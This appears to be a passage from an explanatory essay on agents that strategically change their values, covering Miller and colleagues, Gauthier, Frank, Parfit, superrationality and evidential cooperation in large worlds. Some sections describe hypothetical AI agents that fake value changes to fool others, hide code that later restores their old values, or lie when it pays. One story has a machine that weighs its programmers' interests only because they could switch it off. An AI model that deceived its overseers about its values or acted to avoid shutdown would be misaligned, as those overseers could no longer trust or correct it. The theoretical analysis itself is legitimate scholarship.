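Miller and colleagues state the puzzle in general terms. Let π be the best behaviour according to an agent's utility function U, and π′ the best behaviour according to a new function U′. If π′ did better than π according to U, then π wouldn't be the best behaviour according to U. They answer that π′ can include the act of changing U. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot his victim unless the victim's utility function changes, whatever else the victim does.

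Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an agent to change its utility function in this way. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function if it changes. It must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. Miller and colleagues think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, but that it will usually hold only if the other two do.

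How much an agent should change its values therefore depends on its environment. An agent much more powerful than all others can keep its values because it doesn't need to please anyone. An agent with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes, and one that faces intense competition may give up nearly everything it originally cared about. A more intelligent agent will also see different ways to gain by changing its values. Miller and colleagues argue that this weighs against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They accept a weaker version, in which each combination is possible in some environment.

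An agent can benefit from adopting values that are unkind or unlike anyone else's. For example, suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips, and that was all it originally wanted.

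Honesty doesn't always benefit an agent either. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the surrounding fields. Suppose the castle and its fields are worth 10 and a raid destroys 2 of that. If everyone knows that the agent is willing to lie, nobody believes what it says, so it always suffers a raid and keeps 8. If everyone knows that it can't lie, an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, because the agent would have announced a strong one. The agent keeps 10 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 5.

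### Constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever best serves its preferences, given what others do. His "constrained maximiser" does its part in a mutually beneficial arrangement even when it could gain by cheating, but only if it expects the others to do theirs.

Suppose two people each get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0. If everyone could read everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and get 2, and straightforward maximisers would get 1. Gauthier assumes that people are only partly transparent. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability 0.8. When one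 meets a straightforward maximiser, it is deceived with probability 0.2. The expected payoffs are

constrained: 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.3

straightforward: 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

If the probability of deception rises to 0.3, constrained maximisers get a payoff of 1.25 and everyone else gets 1.3. For constraint to be the better strategy in this population, mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as deception. If only a tenth of people are constrained maximisers, it has to be more than eleven times as likely.

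A constrained maximiser changes how she acts on her preferences, but not the preferences themselves. Nora might do better to become one than to convert to Tom's cause. If she converts and Tom doesn't notice, he will plant his plot, she will plant hers, and there will be no birds. If she becomes someone who repays favours, she will plant her plot only if Tom goes first, and otherwise she keeps her 2 pairs. Let t be the probability that Tom recognises the change. Conversion gives her 5t pairs on average, which is more than 2 only if t is above 0.4. Becoming someone who repays favours gives her 2 + 3t, which is more than 2 whenever Tom has any chance of noticing. But a disposition to repay favours covers only what both sides count as a favour. Someone who cares about hungry families will also help in ways no agreement mentions, so Tom may value her conversion more.

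### Emotions as commitments

People seldom decide to acquire such dispositions. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions supply them. Suppose Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. To recover it, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cared only about money, he would let the matter drop, and Smith could safely steal the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones loses nothing. Frank thinks guilt can likewise make a person's promises believable, and love can reassure a partner who might otherwise fear being left for someone better.

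These emotions help only if others can detect them. Frank points to blushing and to facial expressions that few people can produce at will. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, strangers who talked for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma predicted each other's choices better than chance.

Detection takes effort, so Frank expects honest people and cheats to coexist. Suppose an honest person can check potential partners and be sure of finding another honest one, but the effort lowers her payoff by 0.5. With the payoffs above, checking gives her 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If she doesn't check, she gets 2 when her partner is honest and 0 otherwise, which is better on average if more than three quarters of people are honest. Honest people then stop checking, so cheats do well and become more common. If fewer than three quarters are honest, checking gives the higher average payoff,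 and cheats are left to deal with each other.

In Frank's account, the emotions serve a person's material interests, but she may never have valued those interests above everything else. Jones might think that justice matters more than money. His anger would still make him richer, but it would be odd to say that this fulfils his old values better, since those values were never purely financial.

### Fakes, relapses and drift

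An agent would often do best by only pretending to change its values, if it could convince others. If Nora fools Tom, she gets the 5 pairs on his plot and the 2 on her own. Suppose he always recognises a real conversion, and a pretence fools him with probability s. Pretending then gives her 2 + 5s pairs on average. Really converting gives her 5, so it is better only if s is below 0.6.

Miller and colleagues therefore expect agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent could show others its code, rewrite the code so that its goals are easier to read, or submit the code to a program that reveals only its utility function. Some agents may choose values that are easy to verify. Agents also reveal their values through their actions, so to hide their values they must sometimes act against them.

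A change can also be real but temporary. An agent might adopt new values but hide a program near its code that later restores the old ones. The changed agent wouldn't want its old values back, so it would use resources to search itself for such a program. Others would still suspect a relapse. The resources used and the remaining distrust both make the change less valuable.

An agent's ability to modify itself also makes ordinary reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating. An agent that breaks a promise can win back trust by modifying itself, so it has less to lose. An agent that doesn't modify itself may look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare it to someone on a first date who could cast a spell that everyone knows would compel her to tell the truth, but doesn't.

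Several changes of values that each seem worthwhile can together be disastrous by the original values. The paperclip and thumbtack maximisers that each agreed to value the two products equally might later meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. If war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then with a weight of half on each product, war scores 40 and giving in scores 50. They therefore give in, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips.

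Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip maximiser first changed its values, it should have added a condition that it would change them again only if doing so was also better by its original values. But this condition gives its partner little protection. A thumbtack maximiser will hesitate to trust an ally that could stop caring about thumbtacks the next time it changes its values.

### Competition for allies

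The pressure to change one's values is strongest when many equally able agents compete to survive. Miller and colleagues imagine an environment in which all agents have the same technology, any that fall slightly behind their neighbours die, and they do not coordinate to limit the competition. Each agent gives a fraction p of its utility function's weight to influencing other agents, for example by being loyal to allies, and the remaining 1 − p to its other goals. If not betraying friends makes up 50% of Bill's utility function and 51% of Cindy's, Cindy is the more attractive ally, other things being equal. Since a higher p brings in more resources, competition pushes p towards 1.

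They compare this to a starving city where a wizard offers to free 70% of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death. The residents would all be better off if they could enforce a limit. Agents could likewise agree on a maximum p, but each would be tempted to exceed it, perhaps in a way that only one useful neighbour could see.

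If a single utility function is best for gaining resources, every agent without it will die, and the survivors will all have nearly the same values. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. Different functions may work best in different parts of the universe, or the best one may depend on which functions other agents have. Suppose that when an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gets 4 units of resources and the passive one gets 1. Two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive agents get nothing. The two types do equally well when two thirds of agents are aggressive, so neither displaces the other. Convergence might also help agents cooperate, which would weaken the competition that caused it.

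An agent in this environment serves its original values better by changing its values than by dying. In the story that opens the paper, a machine that once cared only about paperclips ends up giving them a small weight among its values, but it still uses an enormous amount of resources to make them. Nearly all its rivals have also come to care slightly about paperclips. However, all the agents would have served their original values better by limiting the competition and keeping more of those values.

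Strategic pressure can also weaken the values agents share, as when free riders stop valuing a moral public good so that nobody asks them to pay for it. This backfires if the organisers have already committed to a contract that takes effect only if everyone who ever valued the good signs it. A free rider who no longer values the good will refuse to sign, so the contract will fail and she will be worse off by her original values. But the organisers must be able to verify what everyone used to value, and Forethought thinks the problem may have no solution.

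### The distortion objection

Nora's new concern for families may make more birds nest, but she acquired it because of its effect on Tom. If Tom had cared about tidy paths instead, she would have had the same reason to start caring about them. The distortion objection is that when an agent picks values based on how others will respond to them, the usefulness of those values gives it no reason to think they are closer to a moral truth or to what it would value on reflection.

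The objection does not show that the new values are bad. Many moral views approve of honesty, gratitude and concern for others, all of which can make someone a more attractive ally. But vengefulness and stubborn bargaining can also be advantageous, while caring about beings that can neither help nor harm you brings no such advantage. The machine in the opening story first gives weight to its programmers, who could switch it off, and later to humanity, because people outside its circle of concern might do the same, a threat that hens could not have posed.

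Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a belief can be rational to acquire without being true. In one of his stories, a man on a desert island enslaves another by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave turns himself into someone who ignores threats and believes that this is always rational. His master sees the change and has no reason to threaten him again, so he is free. One day the master forgets and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it in that case. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have such a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

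Parfit also gives a short argument against treating usefulness as evidence. Suppose self-interest theory, on which each person should do what is best for themselves, implies that we should believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us. If the theory is true, that belief is false, and if the theory is false, its implications are no evidence for the belief. Similarly, Nora's concern for birds can give her a reason to care about families, but not a reason to think that families matter.

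Someone who only wants their present values fulfilled may not mind this. If Nora expects 5 pairs of birds instead of 2, she has a good reason to change her values even if the new ones are arbitrary. The objection matters more to someone who also wants to hold true or well-considered values, since the change may remove the motive to correct a mistake. After she changes, Nora will judge any further change partly by how it affects the food bank.

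### Parents who favour their own children

Parfit's best-known argument about self-defeat starts from moral aims that people already have. Under ordinary morality, parents should give priority to their own children. Suppose Ana's child and Ben's child each face two harms, one causing 3 days of pain and the other 5. Ana can save her own child from the lesser harm or Ben's child from the greater one, and Ben has the corresponding choice. They can't communicate, and neither's choice affects the other's.

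| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana helps her own child | Both children suffer 5 days | Ana's child suffers 0 days, Ben's 8 |
| Ana helps Ben's child | Ana's child suffers 8 days, Ben's 0 | Both children suffer 3 days |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's child suffers 3 days less if she helps her own child. The same is true of Ben. So if each does what common-sense morality seems to require, both children suffer 5 days instead of 3. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit calls a moral theory self-defeating if it tells people to do what will make them achieve their moral aims less well. The outcome is worse even if Ana cares only about her own child, so his argument doesn't assume that she should care equally about both.

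Self-interest theory faces the same difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma, but Parfit doesn't think this refutes it, because the theory tells each person what is rational for them individually, and each does succeed individually. He holds common-sense morality to a higher standard because he thinks morality must also work when everyone follows it. According to *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams, 1989), Parfit thinks self-interest theory, consequentialism and common-sense morality are all self-defeating in some way, but only common-sense morality fails in its own terms as a result. Adams disputes this conclusion.

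Parfit proposes revising common-sense morality for cases where it is self-defeating. In these cases, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve each person's own moral aims. If some people won't, each person should still do their part, provided they believe enough others will.

Suppose ten families in a village fish an overfished lake. If a parent catches less, his own children lose 3 meals now, but the recovering stock later provides 1 extra meal for every family, including his own. If all ten hold back, each family gains 10 − 3 = 7 meals. If only two do, their families lose 1 meal each. "Enough" here means four, the smallest number that leaves those who hold back better off than if nobody had, since each then gains 4 − 3 = 1 meal. On Parfit's revision, a parent should hold back if he believes that at least four parents, including him, will do so. His own children would still get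 2 more meals if he alone went back to fishing freely, so Parfit thinks the village needs a moral requirement and can't rely on parents' love for their children.

Parfit doesn't want parents to stop loving their children, even when love prevents them from following his revision. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Six children live if both save the other's, but only two if both save their own. Parfit accepts that loving parents may be unable to let their own child die to save three others, but still thinks it is better on the whole that they love their children. So his revision mostly changes what people should do to achieve their aims, and largely avoids the distortion objection.

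### Is the revision needed?

Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, thinks collective self-defeat is a serious objection to a moral theory if morality is concerned with the kind of case in which the problem arises and the theory can be revised to remove the problem. He thinks both conditions hold here, because morality largely regulates what people do together and Parfit has supplied a revision. But he leaves open whether common-sense morality tells the parents in the village to fish without restraint.

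Several critics deny that it does. Hammerton (2020) reports in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* that they argue common-sense morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent such cases, and that Parfit made a significant concession to them in 1986. Parfit had already observed that if Ana and Ben could talk, then under ordinary morality they should promise to help each other's child, because making that promise would be best for their own children. His revision therefore matters most when people can't make such promises.

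Another worry is that the revision is an ad hoc fix for the cases that cause trouble. Hammerton replies that a small repair to an otherwise plausible theory is legitimate. He also cites Parfit's view that moral theories often go wrong by counting only the effects of single acts, and not the effects of what people do together. The philosopher Frank Jackson disputes that this is a mistake.

Hammerton extends the revision to theories that build moral prohibitions into each person's ranking of outcomes. In a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau, Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless someone intervenes. Each has a drug that prevents one of their own killings if they take it, or two of the other person's if they give it away. If each cares most about not killing anyone personally, each takes their own drug and kills two children. If they swapped drugs, each would kill only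 one. Hammerton proposes that such theories rank the outcome in which both cooperate above every outcome in which they don't.

This changes how Debbie ranks outcomes as well as how she acts. By her old ranking, the best outcome was to take her own drug and receive Charlie's too, so that she killed nobody and he killed three. By the new ranking, each killing one is better than that. If both adopt the new ranking and cooperate, Debbie kills one child instead of two, so she does better by her old values as well. An outsider who counts every death equally would also approve, since the total falls from four to two.

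But neither Debbie nor Ana does better by changing alone, unless the change affects what the other person does. If Ben could see that Ana had adopted the revised morality, he might help her child because he expected her to help his, just as Tom let his plot grow wild for Nora. In Parfit's case Ben can't see this, so if Ana helps Ben's child, she adds 3 days to her own child's pain whatever Ben does.

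## Trading with agents one can never meet

Ana's choice has no effect on Ben's, but she may learn something from it about what he will do. Suppose Ben's mind works exactly as hers does, and their situations match in every detail that matters. Then any reasoning that leads her to help her own child will also lead him to help his. Only two of the four outcomes in the table can occur: both children suffer 5 days, or both suffer 3. She therefore seems to have a reason to help Ben's child, although doing so will not cause him to help hers.

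Theories of rational choice differ on this case. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Since Ana cannot affect Ben's choice, she should help her own child, as before. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act with the highest expected value given that she performs it. She should therefore help Ben's child, because if she does, she can be sure that he is helping hers.

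The twins need not be identical. Suppose Ben makes the same choice as Ana with probability m. If she helps his child, hers suffers 3m + 8(1 − m) days on average, and if she helps her own, 5m days. Helping his is better if m is above 0.8. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives the general rule. An agent should cooperate if

benefit to the other > cost to oneself / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

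where P(C|C) is the probability that the other cooperates if the agent does, and P(C|D) is the probability that the other cooperates if the agent doesn't. When the two choices match 80% of the time, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit has to be more than 5/3 of the cost. Ana can spare Ben's child 5 days at a cost of 3 days to her own, which is exactly 5/3.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of cooperation superrationality in 1983. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people who cannot communicate each send in the letter C or D. A player who sends C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and a player who sends D adds $5 to her own. Each player gets $5 more by sending D, whatever the others do. But they get only $5 each if all of them send D, compared with $38 each if all of them send C. Hofstadter argued that if the players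 know they all reason alike, each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion she does. He compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it.

The other players have no reason to favour a player called Dennis, even if he hopes to find that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If he looks for a rule that exempts him from cooperating, that is evidence that the others are looking for rules that exempt them.

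Knowing too much about the other players also undermines cooperation. Suppose a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so evidential decision theory recommends D. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, nearly everyone defects. The players would have done better to commit to C before hearing the prediction. Updateless decision theory requires an agent to do what it would have committed to before learning its present situation.

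The argument fails if causal decision theory is correct, and many philosophers think it is. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

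In a common objection to evidential reasoning, a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum, while gum itself gives slight protection against abscesses. Chewing gum is then a bad sign about one's genes, but refusing it only gives up the protection. Oesterheld replies that the gene produces this correlation by influencing the choice, whereas the twins' choices match because they follow the same reasoning. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with the twin. He adds that someone who refuses gum because of a medical study learns little about her genes from the refusal, since the study explains it.

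These replies answer one counterexample to superrationality, but they don't show that causal decision theory is wrong about the twins. Supporters of causal decision theory can also justify cooperation in some cases. If a machine is going to copy Ana tomorrow, she can commit today to cooperating, and her copies will inherit the commitment. She cannot pass a commitment to agents who already exist elsewhere.

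### Helping those who cannot help back

In 2006, Gary Drescher extended this reasoning to ethics. The agent who benefits from one's help need not be the one who helps in return. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of people who don't know their positions. Each can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But if everyone reasons alike, someone who gives can expect $5 from the person before her, while someone who keeps the $2 can expect nothing more.

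A powerful civilisation that discovers a weak one is in a similar position. It could destroy the weak one and take its resources without fear of revenge, but it doesn't know whether a still stronger civilisation will one day discover it. If it spares the weak civilisation, its choice is some evidence that a stronger one would do the same for it.

It also matters here that the people in the line don't know their places. If they did, the first would know that nobody came before her and would keep the $2. The second could work this out and do the same, and so on down the line. The giving would continue only if they were all updateless or avoided thinking the problem through.

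### A universe with enough partners

Oesterheld thinks superrationality has little practical use between people on Earth, because they are rarely similar enough and usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He applies it instead to agents we can't observe. Space may be infinite, or there may be many universes, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies. If so, there are probably a great many agents who reason about cooperation much as we do, and some of them will have different values.

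Suppose a woman cares only about reducing suffering, and her world has little of it left. With what she has left, she could add 1 point by her own values, or 100 points by the values of those who care about art and discovery. Far away, an art lover has filled her world with interesting things but left much suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can treat her own choice to help as evidence that the other will too, and so expect to gain 100 points when she gives up 1. This kind of cooperation is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld called it multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR).

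The woman gains only if she cares about suffering that she will never see or affect. Someone who cares only about her own experiences, or about not doing wrong herself, gains nothing from the exchange. Oesterheld lists other conditions. Cooperators must be able to find out roughly what distant agents value and to provide it, and both sides must gain. In one of his examples, a species cares only about its own members, who could not exist under our laws of physics, so we cannot help them. In another, a queen wants only paperclips and a king in another universe wants only staples, and they have no more to gain from a deal than Tomasik's two maximisers had.

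Most distant agents will resemble the woman far less than Ana's twin resembles Ana. Oesterheld replies that weak correlations can add up. If the woman's cooperation raises each of a billion agents' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million more cooperators.

That number can be misleading, because agents who share her values respond too, and their cooperation is a loss for her side. Suppose a billion agents share her values and another billion hold a different set. Each can either produce 1 point for their own side or cooperate by producing 3 points for the other. If her cooperation makes everyone 1% more likely to cooperate, her side gives up 10 million points and receives 30 million. At 0.01%, it would still receive three times what it gives up. But if her cooperation makes her own side 10% more likely to cooperate and the other side only 1%, her side gives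 up 100 million points and still receives only 30 million. Trade can therefore work even when correlations are weak, as long as they aren't much weaker with agents who have different values than with agents who share hers.

In the extreme case, she might correlate only with near-copies of herself, who want the same things and have nothing to trade. Oesterheld doubts this, because a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals and is compatible with almost any goals. He points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter but have quite different values. But two people from the same intellectual circle are weak evidence about agents across the universe, and how closely values are linked to styles of reasoning remains an open question.

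### Acausal trade and ECL

Acausal trade means cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. People often use the term more narrowly, in contrast with ECL, to mean that each trader predicts the other, perhaps by simulating it, and helps because it predicts that the other will help only if it helps too. The traders need not be alike. A human and a very alien machine could trade if each understood the other well enough.

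ECL relies on the cooperator's similarity to others, which makes her choice evidence about theirs. She doesn't need a model of any particular partner. A trader has no reason to help an agent that could never give anything back, but someone who practises ECL may do so, as in the line of people passing on $5, because others who can help her may be following the same policy.

Oesterheld argues that she can still safely refuse to help agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, since all cooperators know that this rule won't exclude them. It would be risky to also exclude everyone too weak to help her in return, because that is evidence that stronger agents will exclude her. Some non-cooperators will benefit by accident because they share the values she helps, but this doesn't affect her decision, which depends only on the agents whose choices correlate with hers. The rule against helping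 non-cooperators is harder to apply when correlation is a matter of degree, and Oesterheld leaves open whether cooperators would then form clusters with the agents most like them.

### One sum for all cooperators

An agent that decides to cooperate needs to know how much weight to give other agents' values. Oesterheld concludes that all cooperators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. He derives the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem and argues for impartial weights by considering what happens without them.

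Suppose two distant agents each give 60% weight to their own values and 40% to the other's. Each can produce 10 points for itself or 11 for the other. Helping itself scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and helping the other scores 0.4 × 11 = 4.4, so both help themselves and get 10. With equal weights, both would help the other and get 11. Any bias towards their own values makes agents miss some gains like this, and an agent that allows itself such a bias has evidence that others do the same.

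Oesterheld had no formal proof that biased weights are always wasteful. Treutlein later proved that all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. The proof doesn't require this sum to be impartial. The outcome could be just as efficient if every agent in the universe maximised a sum that gave 90% of the weight to one agent's values. The case for impartiality depends on the other agents having no reason to choose that sum.

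Oesterheld suggests setting the weights so that each cooperator expects the same gain from the compromise, perhaps in proportion to the resources it contributes. The answer can then depend on when the agents settle the weights. In one of his examples, two agents will each control a distant cake machine, but don't yet know whether it makes strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will be able to send itself 1 kilo or send the other 1.2 kilos. Suppose the two flavours are equally likely, and a kilo is worth 2 points to the agent that prefers that flavour and 1 point to the other:

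| Policy | Expected points for each | Points for the strawberry lover if the cake is vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own cake | 1.5 | 1 |
| Each always sends cake to the other | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both maximise the equal-weight sum | 2.2 | 0 |

Both agents prefer the equal-weight sum before they know the flavour, but one of them will regret it afterwards. Oesterheld thinks they should be updateless and stick to that sum.

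Agents who maximize a common sum also may not know who should do what. Suppose each of 20 people will win $1 billion if exactly 5 of them reply to a letter, and nobody wins otherwise. They all want 5 replies, but they don't know which 5 people should reply. If they reason alike, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, and exactly 5 will then reply about 20% of the time. Distant cooperators face this problem if, for example, some of them want at least one proof of a theorem to exist somewhere and don't care about further copies. It doesn't arise for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, since happiness in one place adds to the total whatever happens elsewhere.

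### Rules of thumb

No human could calculate the common sum, so Lukas Gloor proposes simpler rules in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing suffering. He calls the post "half-baked" and its practical advice highly speculative. His basic rule is to benefit other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and not to harm them for a small gain.

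His fuller procedure starts with value systems that people on Earth hold. Someone following it weights them by the number and influence of their supporters who take ECL seriously, then corrects for historical accidents that made some unusually popular. She asks supporters what they most want done, and drops projects in which two sides merely obstruct each other, like Rebecca's and Christopher's donations. She mostly does what she is better placed to do than other cooperators, but sometimes picks a rare value system at random and spends time learning how to help it.

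One reason to start with values on Earth is that we know so little about everyone else's. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a future designed by someone who understood everything about them except boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. An attempt to help aliens could go wrong in the same way. Oesterheld thinks a rough understanding would still be much better than none. He hopes that studying biological and cultural evolution will show which values are common, and that our better-informed descendants will do most of the cooperating.

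Gloor sees less need to guess at unfamiliar values. If we help only the values we know well, this is evidence that alien civilisations help the values they know well, which seems an efficient division of labour. Including more value systems wouldn't necessarily bring larger gains, because each cooperator would divide its attention among more of them. For the same reason, he rejects the argument that ECL is worth betting on because our decisions would have vastly wider influence if it worked.

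Gloor worries most about what he calls superrationalizing, or following a different rule from the one you think you are following. Suppose most cooperators want roughly what the Straightforwardists want, while the Complicatedists have unusual aims that are hard to serve. A Straightforwardist might decide that everyone should support the most popular projects. But she finds this rule attractive because it favours her, and the Complicatedists don't share that reason, so her choice is no evidence that they will follow it.

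A Complicatedist can make the opposite mistake by working on a popular project that does nothing for her own values, trusting that someone else will notice a rare chance to help them. If even she never looks for such chances, she has little reason to expect people who benefit from the popular project to do so. Gloor tentatively concludes that it is safer to work on projects that one's own values already favour to some degree, even though the possible gains are smaller. He is also sceptical of updateless compromise, because most people already have some idea whether it would favour their values, and those who expect to lose may not commit to it.

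### ECL as a bargaining problem

Treutlein, who wrote his report in 2018 and revised it in 2023, treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which the parties don't know who the others are. Each of n agents lives in a separate universe and has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances. An agent knows its own type and has beliefs about how common each type is elsewhere. If what happens in different universes simply adds up, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

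what it produces for itself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′, t)

where p(t′|t) is the probability it gives to any other agent's being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ produces for type t. When n is large, almost all of the expected utility comes from the sum, so what the agent does for itself in its own universe hardly matters. A compromise is good for it if the expected help from other types outweighs what agents of its own type give up.

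Treutlein rejects normalisation as a way to choose the compromise. He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might serve as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for agents to settle on it without talking. He also shows that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium, a pattern of beliefs in which each agent's action is best given what that action indicates about everyone else's. Mutual cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium.

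This shows that the Nash compromise is consistent with superrational reasoning, but many other compromises are too. Treutlein proves that an outcome is also a dependency equilibrium if every agent does at least as well in it as they would if all agents pursued only their own values. Agents therefore need a further reason to expect others to choose the same compromise.

Another open problem is how to choose the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal, since agents in ECL don't bargain. They might assume that everyone would pursue their own values, or that everyone would choose the most effective threat. Agents in ECL can't make explicit threats, but Treutlein doesn't rule threats out, since the agents may be imitating real bargainers.

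Some agents may also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. Treutlein proves that if utilities add up across universes, there is always some compromise that no group would want to leave, provided that groups expect the worst from outsiders, short of deliberate threats. If groups expect outsiders simply to pursue their own values, there may be no such compromise. One reason is that cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

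### Partners who may not exist

Stuart Armstrong's 2017 *Acausal trade* uses a simpler model, in which agents live in separate rooms and will never meet. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and has utility function uᵢ. Each agent can act only in its own room, where it may give up some of its own utility to increase another agent's. The model leaves out infinite universes, disputes about how to compare utilities, and deals that agents might have made before knowing who they were.

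Suppose there are two rooms, and helping gets harder the more an agent does it. After an agent has given the other x points, it loses x for each further point it gives, so it loses x²/2 in total by giving x points. If both agents certainly exist, each should give until it would lose as much from giving a further point as it would get in return. Each therefore gives 1 point, loses 1/2 by doing so, and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

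Now suppose each knows that it exists itself but gives the other only a probability q of existing. An extra point of help brings an expected return of q, so each stops giving when x reaches q:

| Probability that the other exists | Points given | Cost | Expected points received | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

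Halving the probability that a partner exists cuts the gain from trade to a quarter, because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. Armstrong calls this the double decrease. The same happens if agents doubt whether their partners will keep to the deal. Losing a partner that everyone knows exists does not always have this effect. If three agents certainly exist, and each can help the other two only separately, each gains 1 point. Removing one of them halves the gain of each remaining agent to 1/2 point.

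Treutlein finds a similar pattern when agents are unsure how common other values are. Suppose there are two types of agent, resources have square-root returns, and each agent thinks a fraction q of the others belong to the other type. If q is 1/2, each agent should spend half its resources on the other type's values, and both types gain about 41% compared with no cooperation. If q is 1/4, each should spend only 10% on the other type's values, and both gain about 5%. If q is 1/10, the gain is only about 0.6%. The gain shrinks more slowly with logarithmic returns, because spending on an agent's own values has faster diminishing returns and the agent can give more away with little loss.

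These figures matter for ECL because every step of the argument is uncertain. If someone doubts that distant agents exist, that they reason as she does, or that she knows what they want, she should often reduce her help by more than any one of these doubts suggests.

### When to fund what others also value

So far, the agents have helped each other with different aims. They may also share an aim that none of them puts first. Forethought argues that ECL suits moral public goods especially well, and gives a ratio for deciding whether to fund one:

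correlated agents who share one's consensus values / correlated agents who share one's idiosyncratic values

Consensus values favour the shared good, and idiosyncratic values favour private goods such as simulations of oneself. If an agent spends a dollar on the shared good, correlated agents do the same, and it values what all of them produce. If it spends the dollar on simulations of itself, correlated agents simulate themselves, and it values those simulations only when the agents who make them share its idiosyncratic values. Suppose it values a dollar's worth of its private good k times as much as a dollar's worth of the shared good. It should fund the shared good if the correlated agents outnumber those who share its idiosyncratic values by a factor of more than k, counting itself in both groups.

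Suppose an agent values its private good 1,000 times as much as the shared one. Five million correlated agents share its consensus values, and 2,000 of them also share its idiosyncratic values. The first group is 2,500 times as large as the second, which is more than 1,000, so the agent should fund the shared good. Even a dictator who owned the whole Earth could have this reason to fund it, although bargaining on Earth would give him none. An agent cannot gain by keeping its dollar and letting the others pay, because keeping it is evidence that they are keeping theirs.

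Forethought notes that the ratio should weight each agent by how strongly its choice correlates, which can reverse the answer. If the 2,000 most similar agents have a correlation of 0.5 and the rest have 0.01, the weighted ratio is about 50,980/1,000, or 51, and the agent should fund its private good. The shared good would be worth funding only if the correlation with the rest were at least about 0.2. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely idiosyncratic values correlate with decision procedures, and so about how large the ratio is likely to be.

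The ratio is much more favourable for someone whose private values concern only herself, because no other agent shares them. With 5 million partners, a correlation of 0.01 would multiply each dollar she gave to the shared good by about 50,000.

### Universes that specialise

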